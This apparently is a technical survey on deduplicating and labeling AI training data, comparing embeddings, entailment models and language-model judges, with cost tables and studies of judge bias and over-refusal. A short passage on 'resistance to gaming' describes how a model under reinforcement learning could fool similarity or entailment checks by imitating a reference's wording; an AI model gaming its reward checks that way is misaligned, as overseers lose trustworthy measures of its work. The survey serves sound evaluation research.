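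Appropriate cutoffs can differ widely even for the same encoder. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 prompts for testing whether models refuse one phrasing of a harmless request and accept another. It counts a rewording as having the same intent if its MiniLM similarity to the original is at least 0.60. A team that deduplicated this set at 0.60 would reduce each group of rewordings to a single prompt and could no longer run the test.

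### A measured curve for programming problems

These cutoffs come without an estimate of how often pairs at each similarity really are duplicates, which Spiesberger and colleagues provide. They used llama-embed-nemotron-8B, a recent encoder, and took pairs of training texts and test problems from the top 0.1 percent by similarity. An LLM judge then labeled 128,408 pairs. Below a cosine of about 0.35, fewer than 1 percent were duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8.

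The suggested practical cutoff is 0.5 to 0.6, where the curve is steepest. This range is sensible for finding possible duplicates but poor for deleting them automatically. If the curve is roughly symmetrical, only about 30 to 40 percent of pairs at its steepest point are duplicates. Even above 0.8, 15 to 40 percent of pairs are not duplicates.

A team can't apply this curve to safety prompts, mainly because "duplicate" means something different there. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Another 1.6 and 4.1 percent, respectively, were logical complements, such as selecting the even numbers from a list and selecting the odd ones, where a programmer who can solve one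 can solve the other. In safety data, a team may need to keep both a request and its opposite.

The relation between similarity and duplication also varied within the study. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, most of the highly similar training texts that weren't exact copies were much easier puzzles. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the highest similarity was around 0.4, and a manual check found no duplicates. A different encoder or a different share of true duplicates would shift the curve further. The judge also missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which people had found that the training problem covered the test problem, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

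A team can plot the share of duplicates against similarity for its own data by sorting pairs into narrow similarity bands and labeling a sample from each band by hand. Safety prompts need a stricter definition of a duplicate than programming problems do. Two safety prompts are duplicates only if the same response would be right for both.

### How deduplication breaks up contrast pairs

Safety datasets often contain contrast pairs, nearly identical prompts that call for opposite behavior. These pairs teach a model which detail matters. Without them, a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse similar but harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) addresses this problem by first training a model to separate its internal representations of toxic prompts from those of prompts that only seem toxic, then teaching it to refuse.

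The table below compares each of three example prompts with the one in the first row. The Jaccard indexes are computed from real word counts, but the cosines are invented.

| Prompt | Right behavior | Jaccard index | Cosine (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick the lock on my own front door? | Answer | – | – |
| How do I pick the lock on my neighbor's front door? | Refuse | 0.83 | 0.94 |
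| I'm locked out of my house. How can I open the door without a key? | Answer | 0.24 | 0.78 |

At a cutoff of 0.80, a greedy filter keeps the first and third prompts and deletes the second, which leaves the dataset with two examples of helping someone into a house and none of refusing. The third prompt is more redundant than the second, but no cutoff would delete the third and keep the second. MinHash could also delete the wrong prompt, because the first two share 10 of their 12 distinct words.

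Measurements from related settings suggest that the invented values are plausible. In Frias's audit, an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so even a cutoff of 0.95 would have deleted one of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that harmless prompts that models tend to refuse are closer to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts are. That result comes from the internal layers of language models, not sentence embeddings, and it compares groups of prompts instead of matched pairs.

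The loss can be hard to see in summary statistics. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 contrast pairs, and 900 of them score above the cutoff. If the harmless prompt always comes first in the file, a greedy filter leaves 1,000 prompts to answer and 100 to refuse, an imbalance that is easy to spot by counting labels. If the order is random, about 550 of each remain, so the labels still look balanced even though only 100 pairs are intact. The harm to the trained model is uncertain, since other examples may teach the same distinction, but a team could measure it by training with and without the filter.

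The simplest protection is to delete a prompt only if it is similar to another prompt with the same label. Even a rough label such as "answer" or "refuse" would be enough to keep the second prompt in the example. If the team knows which prompts belong together, it can also give them a shared group number and exempt the group from deduplication. For uncertain pairs, it can reduce the weight of both examples during training instead of deleting one. Zhou and colleagues list such reweighting as a separate deduplication method.

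*SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents safety classifiers for Southeast Asian languages, also uses labels, but differently. Its filter measures how strongly each word is associated with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then removes examples whose label is easy to guess from such words. This should tend to spare contrast pairs, because most of their words occur equally often with both labels. However, because the filter removes examples for being easy, it may leave real duplicates.

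### Deleting too much or too little

Whether to delete a possible duplicate depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the pair is a true duplicate, F the cost of deleting an item that isn't one, and M the cost of keeping an item that is. Deleting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and keeping has an expected cost of pM, so deletion is the better choice if

p > F / (F + M)

Missing a duplicate in training data wastes a little computation and gives one example extra weight, but a false deletion can remove half of a contrast pair. If a false deletion is nine times as harmful, deletion is justified only when p, the probability that the pair is a duplicate, is above 0.9. The curve for programming problems never rises above 0.9, so under this assumption similarity alone would never justify deleting one.

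The relative harm of the two errors is reversed in decontamination, where a team removes training items that match a test set. Losing one harmless training example usually matters little, while a missed duplicate can inflate the test score. If a missed duplicate is nine times as harmful as a wrong deletion, it makes sense to delete whenever p is above 0.1. On the programming curve, p reaches 0.1 in the lower part of the steep rise.

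Roy Dipta and colleagues do the opposite. They delete a training claim if its similarity to another training claim is at least 0.70, but require 0.90 (or a MinHash match) when comparing it with test claims. They say the higher cutoff helps preserve the test set's distribution, but the filter deletes only training claims, so the test set stays the same either way. They may mean that the training data should still cover the same subjects. However, a reworded test claim with a similarity of 0.85 could remain in the training data.

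Spiesberger and colleagues show that missed duplicates can raise scores even on test items that have no duplicates in the training data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with rewritten versions of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on 125 other mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse toward the end of training. A team therefore can't correct the score just by dropping the test items that were duplicated.

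Fine-tuning on the most similar texts that were not duplicates had almost no effect on MuSR, where accuracy went from 66.0 percent to 68.6 or 65.3, depending on the source of the texts. A similar topic is not enough to inflate a score, so deleting everything on the same subject would waste training data. A low cutoff works better for finding candidates for a judge to confirm. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend replacing cutoffs with a small classifier trained to detect duplicates. Measured against the LLM judge's labels, theirs had a precision of about 97 percent on both sets of programming problems and found 84 to 89 percent of the duplicates.

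Exact matching is still worth running. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test set, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

### Which fields to compare in preference pairs

A preference pair contains a prompt and two responses, so a team has to decide which of these texts to embed. If it embeds only the prompt, two different comparisons for the same prompt would count as duplicates. CuratorKIT chooses the fields based on the type of data. Its exact hash covers the prompt and both responses for preference pairs, and the prompt and all the responses for reinforcement learning data.

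Joining the texts works for an exact hash, but an encoder can give different examples similar vectors. If a prompt has 12 words and each response has 300, the prompt makes up only 2 percent of the text, so a change in it may barely affect the vector. In the example about the lock on the user's own door, the chosen response gives instructions and the rejected one refuses, while in the example about the neighbor's door, the two are swapped. The joined texts contain nearly the same words in a different order, and many encoders are not very sensitive to order.

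A safer method is to embed the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response separately, and to count two pairs as duplicates only if all three similarities are high. In the lock example, one chosen response is an explanation and the other is a refusal, so the filter would keep both pairs. The filter can also compare each chosen response with the other pair's rejected response. If the prompts are similar and both of these comparisons also show high similarity, the two labels may contradict each other, and a person should review the pairs before the filter deletes either one.

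Decontamination needs a different choice of text to compare, because a test item usually has no rejected response. To match the format of the training data, Spiesberger and colleagues compared MBPP questions and solutions separately with web text, but joined them when comparing with chat data, which has prompts and responses.

### What to log

A reviewer needs to see each deleted item next to the one that caused its removal. CuratorKIT already records much of the necessary information. It writes every rejected item to a file with a reason, and stores the name and version of each processing step, the time, and a code that identifies the settings. A separate summary lists how many items each step removed.

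For similarity filters, the log should also contain the kept item's identifier, the similarity score, the encoder and its version, the cutoff, the embedded fields, and both items' labels. The identifier has to remain valid across datasets. CuratorKIT, for example, can save its embeddings between runs, so it may remove an item added in June because that item resembles one accepted in March.

Reviewers can then start with deletions where the two labels differ, since these are the most likely to be broken contrast pairs, and then sample deletions just above the cutoff. If the team keeps the deleted texts as well as their identifiers, it can restore any removed by mistake.

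## Checking labels with entailment models and language model judges

People can review a sample of similarity labels, but a dataset with millions of pairs also needs an automatic check. The main candidates are natural language inference (NLI) models and language model judges. Unlike an encoder, which embeds each text separately, both process the two texts together, so they can compare "165" in one text directly with "145" in the other.

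### How an NLI model reads a pair

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and neutral if it implies neither.

A program joins the two texts into one sequence with a separator token between them. In every layer of the network, each token can draw on the tokens of both texts. A small classifier at the end outputs one number z for each of the three labels, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

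P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the premise is "Chicken is safe to eat at 165 °F" and the hypothesis is the same sentence with "not" added. If the model's logits are −2 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 3 for contradiction, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.6, 4.7 and 94.7 percent.

The training data also helps, because every contradiction in it is a labeled example of two related texts that disagree.

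### Two-way entailment

Entailment has a direction. "Cook chicken and turkey to 165 °F" entails "Cook chicken to 165 °F", but the shorter instruction doesn't entail the longer one. Two texts mean the same thing only if each entails the other:

equivalent(A, B) = 1 if A ⇒ B and B ⇒ A, otherwise 0

Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, use a graded version, the geometric mean of the two entailment probabilities:

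P(A ≡ B) = √( P(A ⇒ B) × P(B ⇒ A) )

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show what a good model should return:

| Text A | Text B | A ⇒ B | B ⇒ A | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken is safe to eat at 165 °F. | You can eat chicken once it reaches 165 °F. | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Chicken is safe to eat at 165 °F. | Chicken is not safe to eat at 165 °F. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
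| The chicken reached at least 165 °F. | The chicken reached at least 145 °F. | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| The lawyer saved the author. | The author saved the lawyer. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the paraphrase in the first row passes a threshold of 0.5. The geometric mean is useful because it stays low unless entailment holds in both directions. In the numeric pair, it holds in only one, since anything that reached 165 °F also reached 145 °F, and an ordinary average would give about 0.50.

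The role-swapped pair is neutral rather than contradictory, because the lawyer and the author could have saved each other on different occasions. A filter that removes only contradictions would keep this pair.

Checking entailment in one direction may be enough for correctness labels. A reply contains nothing unsupported by the reference answer if the reference entails it, and it covers everything in the reference if it entails the reference. The reply "165 °F" should pass the first check, but it fails the second if the reference also explains where to put the thermometer. Neither check can label a preference between two replies that both pass.

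### Weaknesses of entailment models

Negated sentences tend to be rare in the standard NLI training sets, and many of them are labeled "contradiction". A model can therefore learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction regardless of what it negates. A team can test for this with pairs such as "Chicken is unsafe below 165 °F" and "Chicken is not safe below 165 °F", which mean the same thing.

Short answers cause a different problem, because an answer like "165 °F" makes no claim on its own and so can't entail anything. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes a common remedy, adding the question to the premise. Two answers then count as equivalent if the question plus either answer entails the other.

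Even when the input includes the question, two-way entailment can reject a correct match. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one model might answer "Charles Darwin" and another might add that the book appeared in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so the NLI model is correct to reject two-way entailment, but the label should depend only on whether both answers name the same author.

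Long texts usually contain several claims, so some systems check one sentence at a time. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, scores a response by its least supported sentence:

support = minⱼ max_d P(d ⇒ rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is a sentence of the response and d is a source document. This catches a single false claim in a long response, but the model's mistakes also add up. If the model wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported sentences, independently of each other, it will reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent of fully supported responses with ten sentences.

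An NLI model may also fail on texts unlike its training data. The one Frias tried as a fix fell to near chance on separately written rewrites.

### Questions for an LLM judge

A team can ask an LLM judge almost anything, so the question has to match the label the team needs. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train models to report hidden topics from their own fine-tuning, and a judge rates each guess against the true topic on a 5-point scale. Such scores can serve as rewards, but some judges give higher scores than others. In *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience with AI assistants, Gemini-based judges often rated over 90 percent of a model's outputs as good, while GPT-5.2 scored most models from other companies much lower.

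A pairwise judge compares two responses. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judge receives a question and two responses and returns A, B or a tie, along with its reasoning. This is the most direct way to label a preference pair, and it needs no reference answer.

*Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) used two stages to check equivalence when comparing people's and models' answers to questions about driving videos. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, first decided whether two answers were comparable. If they were, it rated them from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, with no zero. In the chicken example, "165 °F" and "Ask your butcher" would stop at the first stage, while "165 °F" and "145 °F" would go on to the second and count as disagreement. Between 79 and 85 percent of the pairs passed the first stage, depending on the type of question.

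Cespedes and colleagues left out questions with purely numeric ratings because the judge often scored identical pairs differently from run to run. A program can compare two numbers exactly, so labeling these questions doesn't require a judge.

When a reference answer exists, the prompt should specify how to use it. Hoche and colleagues have their judge assess only whether an answer matches the reference, not whether the answer is true. A team that needs a graded score can compute it from the judge's next-token probabilities, as Wullschleger and colleagues do. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80.

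Language model judges also make mistakes about meaning. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark for how well assistants remember their users, two judges made errors on 5.0 and 6.2 percent of 1,543 questions. Manual checks of these errors showed that both judges most often failed to recognize whether an answer kept the key meaning of the reference. The Russian judge, POLLUX, erred mostly by being too strict, and DeepSeek-R1 by being too lenient.

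A judge's strictness can also depend on the reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean statutes, reports 88.3 percent agreement between a judge and human evaluators. When the official answer was short, the judge tended to mark down responses that gave more specific details. It also accepted vague answers that left out a necessary name, such as the responsible ministry.

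### Hallucination detection at a fixed coverage

Sinha tested how well embeddings, NLI models and a language model judge flag hallucinations, which are responses that a source document doesn't support. The main benchmark, HaluEval, contains faithful responses and subtly wrong ones written by ChatGPT.

Each method must flag 95 percent of hallucinations, a share called the coverage. Each method scores several hundred known hallucinations, and the program sets the cutoff just low enough to reach that coverage. The false positive rate is the share of faithful responses that the same cutoff flags. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other two, and the final column assumes equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated responses.

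| Method | Hallucinations flagged (%) | Faithful responses flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Accepted responses that are faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94.9 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| BGE reranker (a cross-encoder) | 94.9 | 99 | 48 | 16 |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2 | 57 | 68 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0 | 7 | 80 | 74 |

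The 100 percent false positive rate for embeddings is partly a result of the test design. A detector that flagged 95 percent of all responses at random would have a false positive rate of 95 percent, so any method with little information gets a very high rate under this design. The judge, which had no coverage target, labeled each response "faithful" or "hallucination" and missed a third of the hallucinations.

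Sinha therefore also estimated the embeddings' false positive rate at the judge's coverage of 67 percent. It was about 78 percent, compared with 7 percent for the judge. Random flagging would have given 67 percent, so the embeddings did worse than chance on this benchmark.

The comparison between the NLI models and the judge is less one-sided. Of 100 faithful and 100 hallucinated responses, the judge would accept 93 and 33, and the NLI models 43 and about 7. The NLI models reject more than half of the faithful responses, but a smaller share of what they accept is hallucinated, so a team with plenty of responses might prefer them. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of faithful responses rejected, come from small samples, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 46 to 68 percent for the NLI models and 3 to 14 percent for the judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also a small model from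 2024, so a current one would probably catch more hallucinations.

The reranker reads both texts together, but it is trained to score relevance, and a hallucinated response is usually relevant. A single NLI model with the sentence-by-sentence score also failed, because it flagged every faithful response. Sinha concludes that NLI and similarity methods all fail for the same reason, but the gap between 100 and 57 percent suggests that the choice of NLI model and the way of applying it matter a great deal.

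Embeddings did work on one dataset, Natural Questions. Sinha created hallucinations by pairing each document with an answer to a different question on a similar topic. A score that combined embeddings, entailment and token matching flagged 95.8 percent of these and no faithful responses. The two groups' scores didn't overlap and averaged 0.49 and 0.11. Similarity can catch a response that belongs to another question, which is a common fault in badly merged datasets. But a test made only of such swaps would make a similarity labeler look perfect.

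The same combined score fell between these extremes on two other datasets. It flagged 88 percent of faithful responses in RAGTruth, a mix of outputs from six models, and 50 percent in a set of biographies written by GPT-3. The second figure is based on only about 19 faithful texts, because 92 percent of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations. Sinha suggests that older models invent facts that stand out, while newer ones make errors that resemble the source. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in ways other than the age of the models.

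### Agreement between medical annotators

Wullschleger and colleagues wanted to know how often annotators agree when they describe findings in their own words. The usual measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

When observed agreement is 80 percent and chance agreement is 50 percent, κ is 0.60. For free text, the researchers replaced exact matches with scores from embeddings, NLI models or language model judges, and measured how far the resulting κ was from the true κ.

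For their synthetic tests, the researchers took medical terms from standard vocabularies, replaced them with synonyms, and then swapped a known share for different concepts. Embeddings did well when the swaps were random. The researchers then made the swaps harder by using a sibling concept, a broader concept or a term with similar spelling. On ICD-11, a classification of diseases, all three kinds of swap considerably increased the embeddings' error, while most other measures changed little.

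NLI was less reliable on definitions of one to three sentences. A biomedical NLI model's error rose as the swaps got harder, much as the embeddings' error had, while a general NLI model's error stayed stable. Of the most stable measures, only Qwen3.5-9B, when it wrote its probability as text, also had a low overall error.

The researchers repeated the comparison on real captions of skin images and real descriptions of chest X-rays. The true κ was 0.19 for the skin captions and 0.37 for the X-ray descriptions. The table shows the error in κ, so lower is better.

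| Measure | Skin images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.065 | 0.344 |
| Biomedical embeddings | 0.081 | 0.208 |
| General embeddings (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| Biomedical NLI | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| General NLI | 0.072 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, written probability | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, token probability | 0.076 | 0.344 |

On skin images, the embeddings and plain word overlap were both about as good as any other method. On X-rays, the best judge and the biomedical NLI model were clearly better. But that judge's error was more than five times as large when the program read its token probabilities instead of the number it wrote, so a team has to test the whole setup, not just the model.

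This study evaluates a summary statistic, not individual labels. An accepted mismatch and a rejected match can cancel out in κ, but both would remain errors in a training set. The study also covers only two models of each type, with the judges' reasoning mode switched off to save time.

### Different ways of giving the same answer

Hoche and colleagues show more directly how embeddings and NLI fail in opposite ways. They built sets of about 1,000 answer pairs from questions with short factual answers. In one set, a language model changed only the key fact, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. In another, they paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest. In a further set, they paired a full sentence with the bare name in the reference. The table gives average scores.

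| Pair | Desired score | General encoder | NLI model | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different fact | Low | 0.91 | – | 0.45 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | High | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | High | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The general encoder, sentence-t5-large, did best on the Sentence Smith foils, but it still scores pairs of contradictory answers far higher than pairs where a sentence and a name give the same answer. The NLI model rejects many good matches because the two answers differ in length. Hoche and colleagues report no NLI score for the contradictory pairs, so the table can't show which method makes fewer errors overall.

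They also tested how well disagreement among 20 sampled answers predicts that a model's main answer is wrong. Averaged over 18 combinations of models and datasets, yes-or-no entailment gave an AUROC of 0.61. Graded entailment from an off-the-shelf NLI model and cosine similarity from an off-the-shelf encoder both gave about 0.68, although the methods that use them also combine the scores differently.

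Their solution is to retrain the encoder on correct and incorrect answers to the same question, with the question included in the input. This raised the AUROC for cosine to 0.76, and replacing yes-or-no entailment with the retrained encoder raised that method's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73. The study uses judges only to provide the correctness labels for training and evaluation, and doesn't test a judge as an alternative. Any systematic error in the judges' labels could carry over into the encoder.

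### Position, length and family preference

A pairwise judge may choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test is to run each pair again with the responses in reverse order. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different response each time.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language model judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed from 24 percent (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) of a judge's verdicts. A judge that picked at random would reverse 50 percent. Many of the paired summaries may have been about equally good, but a training set would still record these arbitrary choices as preferences.

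*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports more favorable results. It measures how far the share of verdicts for the first response is from one half. This difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. However, the measure can miss order effects that cancel out. If a judge always picks the first position for half the pairs and the second for the other half, the difference is zero even though every verdict reverses when the order changes.

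The direction of position bias isn't stable either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model mostly favored the second. So did Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 pairs the study counts as biased, it picked the second position in both orders for 794 and the first position in both orders for only one. A team therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and correct for it everywhere. It is safer to run both orders and keep a pair only if the same response wins twice.

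Response length seems to affect recent judges less than is often assumed. *Reliability without Validity* reports correlations between length and verdict below 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several others. Correlations this small rule out a strong general preference for longer responses, but judges could still prefer them on particular kinds of questions.

A judge's preference for its own model family looks more serious. In *UXBench*, GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5 to strong models from other companies in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own responses over those of Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.1 more than 74 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, however, tended to underrate Claude models. Some of these preferences may be justified, but a team that builds preference pairs from several models should use a judge from a different family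 than the models that wrote the responses.

The same concern applies to equivalence judgments. In *Robusto-2*, average agreement between people and models fell from 0.22 to about zero when Cespedes and colleagues removed the models related to their Qwen judge.

### Visible labels and the wording of the prompt

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) gives reasons to avoid checking similarity labels by asking a language model judge whether each one is correct. Entity alignment means deciding whether records in two databases describe the same thing. The judges saw two records and a system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified that decision.

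Under a detailed prompt, changing only the displayed decision moved a judge's score by more than 2 points in 53 to 99 percent of pairs. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest judge. The authors point out that this isn't necessarily a bias, because a good judge should lower its score when a correct decision is changed to an incorrect one.

The stronger evidence is that the scores separated correct decisions from incorrect ones poorly. The AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, so in some settings the judges tended to score wrong decisions higher than correct ones. Instructing them to reason through the evidence in eight steps didn't solve the problem. When the model had to make its own decision without seeing the original, the AUROC rose to between 0.93 and 0.95 on medical records. However, results were poor when names were nearly identical and the alignment system was weaker.

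Hiding the decision also changes the task, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing the anchor. On a separate sample of 102 pairs that the two authors scored by hand, Claude Opus 4.7's scores correlated at 0.92 with theirs. Still, leaving the existing label and the cosine score out of the prompt takes no extra work, and an independent verdict is a more useful check.

The judges also relied on names. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal replaced the names in medical records with anonymous ones, scores fell by more than 2 points for 61 to 69 percent of pairs in six of nine conditions. Removing the detailed instructions raised the original scores in all nine conditions, so a cutoff chosen for one prompt may not work for another.

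### Negation in current models

Judges can also make mistakes when their instructions contain a negation. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct. They then asked whether it was *incorrect*, or redefined the responses so that "No" or "False" meant correct.

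The verdicts had an AUROC of 0.67 when the question was negated, 0.62 when "No" meant correct and 0.59 when "False" meant correct. These three prompts and a milder change, in which 0 meant correct, lowered the AUROC by 0.13 on average. A simple classifier on the models' internal states, adjusted to ignore the required wording of the response, still reached about 0.80 on the negated question. The internal states apparently contained usable information about the correct answer that the verdicts often failed to reflect. A deduplication prompt should therefore ask "Do these texts mean the same thing?", with "Yes" meaning that they do, rather than ask whether they differ.

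Larger models also have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. Both models' rates varied across sets of questions.

This experiment tests how well models answer questions that few people ask, not how well they judge labels. A judge that sees a sentence next to its negated copy has an easier task. Still, the result is a good reason to include negated pairs in the test set, even for a recent judge. Small judges need particular care because they were also weak in the FLIP experiments.

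### Cost and resistance to gaming

Wullschleger and colleagues measured the speed of all three methods on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Embeddings processed about 1,100 pairs per second, NLI models 80 to 103, and judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters 1.0 to 1.7. At these rates, a million pairs take about 15 minutes with embeddings, 3 hours with NLI and 170 to 290 hours with a judge.

Each pair in that test was two sets of two to five short terms. Comparing two sets of three terms in both directions takes 18 prompts, so an NLI model or judge would be faster on single short answers than on these sets. Long responses would slow down all three methods.

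Two of the studies report the cost of commercial judges. In 2025, Sinha paid about $0.02 for 200 one-word verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, or $100 per million. In 2026, Ravideshik and Kejriwal paid $577.17 for 153,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, or about $3,800 per million calls of 1,560 tokens each. Running every pair in both orders would double these costs, but they would still be far below the 20 to 50 cents per comparison implied by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

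Cost matters less if a model can learn to fool the check during reinforcement learning. Imitating the reference's style and wording can be enough to fool cosine similarity. One-way entailment from the reference accepts anything the reference supports, so "Chicken needs cooking" could get full marks for the temperature question. Requiring the reply to entail the key fact as well would prevent this. The vague legal answers that passed in *Beyond Case Law* suggest that a language model judge can have the same weakness, although no one was trying to fool that judge.

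The self-hosted costs in the table below are based on the speeds above and an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU hour, so they scale directly with the actual price.

| | Cosine similarity | NLI model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How close are the two vectors? | Does one text follow from the other? | Whatever the prompt asks, including which response is better |
| Typical errors | Accepts changed facts, negations and swapped roles; rejects short or reworded matches | Rejects matches with extra detail; may misread negation; errors add up in long texts | Depends on order, prompt and visible labels; may favor its own model family |
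| Self-hosted cost per million pairs | About $0.25 | About $3 | $170 to $290 |
| Commercial cost per million calls | No figure in these studies | No figure in these studies | $100 (GPT-4o-mini, 2025) to $3,800 (three models, 2026) |
| Repeatability | Same score for the same encoder, apart from rounding | Same score for the same model and text order, apart from rounding | Can change between runs and model versions |
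| Ease of gaming | Easy, by imitating the reference | Easy with one-way entailment, harder if the reply must entail the key fact | Varies; vague answers sometimes pass |

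## Combining the checks and auditing the labels

Running a language model judge takes much more compute than comparing embeddings, so a team can run the less demanding checks first and send the judge only the pairs that remain.

### What each stage may decide

| Stage | May decide alone | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with a loose cutoff | That a pair is too dissimilar to be a match | Every pair above the cutoff |
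| Rules | That two texts are identical after normalization, or that two short answers give different quantities | Everything else, with a flag if numbers, units or negation words differ |
| NLI model or judge | The label of each remaining pair | Flagged pairs that it accepts, and verdicts that change when the order is reversed |
| People | The label of disputed pairs | – |

The number rule extracts each number with its unit, converts the units and checks whether the values agree within a tolerance. With a tolerance of one degree Fahrenheit, "165 °F" matches "74 °C" but not "145 °F". In a long response, a number may be a cooking time or a step number in a list, so a mismatch should only flag the response.

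A program can check for negation by searching both texts for cue words. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) provides a list for medical text that includes "no", "never", "denies" and "ruled out". A team would have to add contractions such as "shouldn't" and drop medical terms such as "unremarkable". A cue that appears in only one text shouldn't decide the label, because "not safe" and "unsafe" mean the same thing.

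Exact checks can work very well on structured questions. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored answers to questions about company data. The system should have reused an answer for 54 of 200 test queries, but not for the other 146. All 146 passed the cosine filter, but the exact checks rejected them all. The system missed seven of the 54 valid matches because their similarity fell below the cutoff.

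No later step could have recovered those seven. If the cosine filter, the rules and the judge keep shares r₁, r₂ and r₃ of the true matches that reach them, the final recall is r₁ × r₂ × r₃. This can't exceed r₁, so the cosine cutoff should be loose.

*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) chose its cutoffs this way to find programming test problems in training data. The lower cutoff, 0.6, kept more than 90 percent of the true overlaps in a development set. It cut the number of pairs sent to GPT-5 from 171,654 to 13,489 and the cost from $1,636 to $129, with no loss of accuracy on the test set. Using cosine similarity alone lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.58. *TRACER* also accepts every pair above 0.9 without a judge. That would be risky for safety data, since Frias found that a drug instruction and its reversal scored 0.96.

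### Deduplication in a study of factual recall

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning helps models recall facts they already know, so its test questions couldn't ask for facts that appeared in the training questions. The study used this kind of pipeline to check for overlap. For each test question, an encoder found the ten most similar training questions, and a program kept those with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then judged whether the test question and each remaining training question asked for the same fact.

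The prompt defines a fact by its subject and relation, so "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Who created Hermione Granger?" count as questions about different facts, although the answer is the same. The procedure removed 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions and 511 of 11,313 from TriviaQA, but only 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA.

The same judge also graded the models' answers. People checked 100 grades from before training and 100 from after it, and agreed with 89 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second. The judge never accepted an answer that people had rejected. But the study reports no similar check of the judge's duplicate verdicts.

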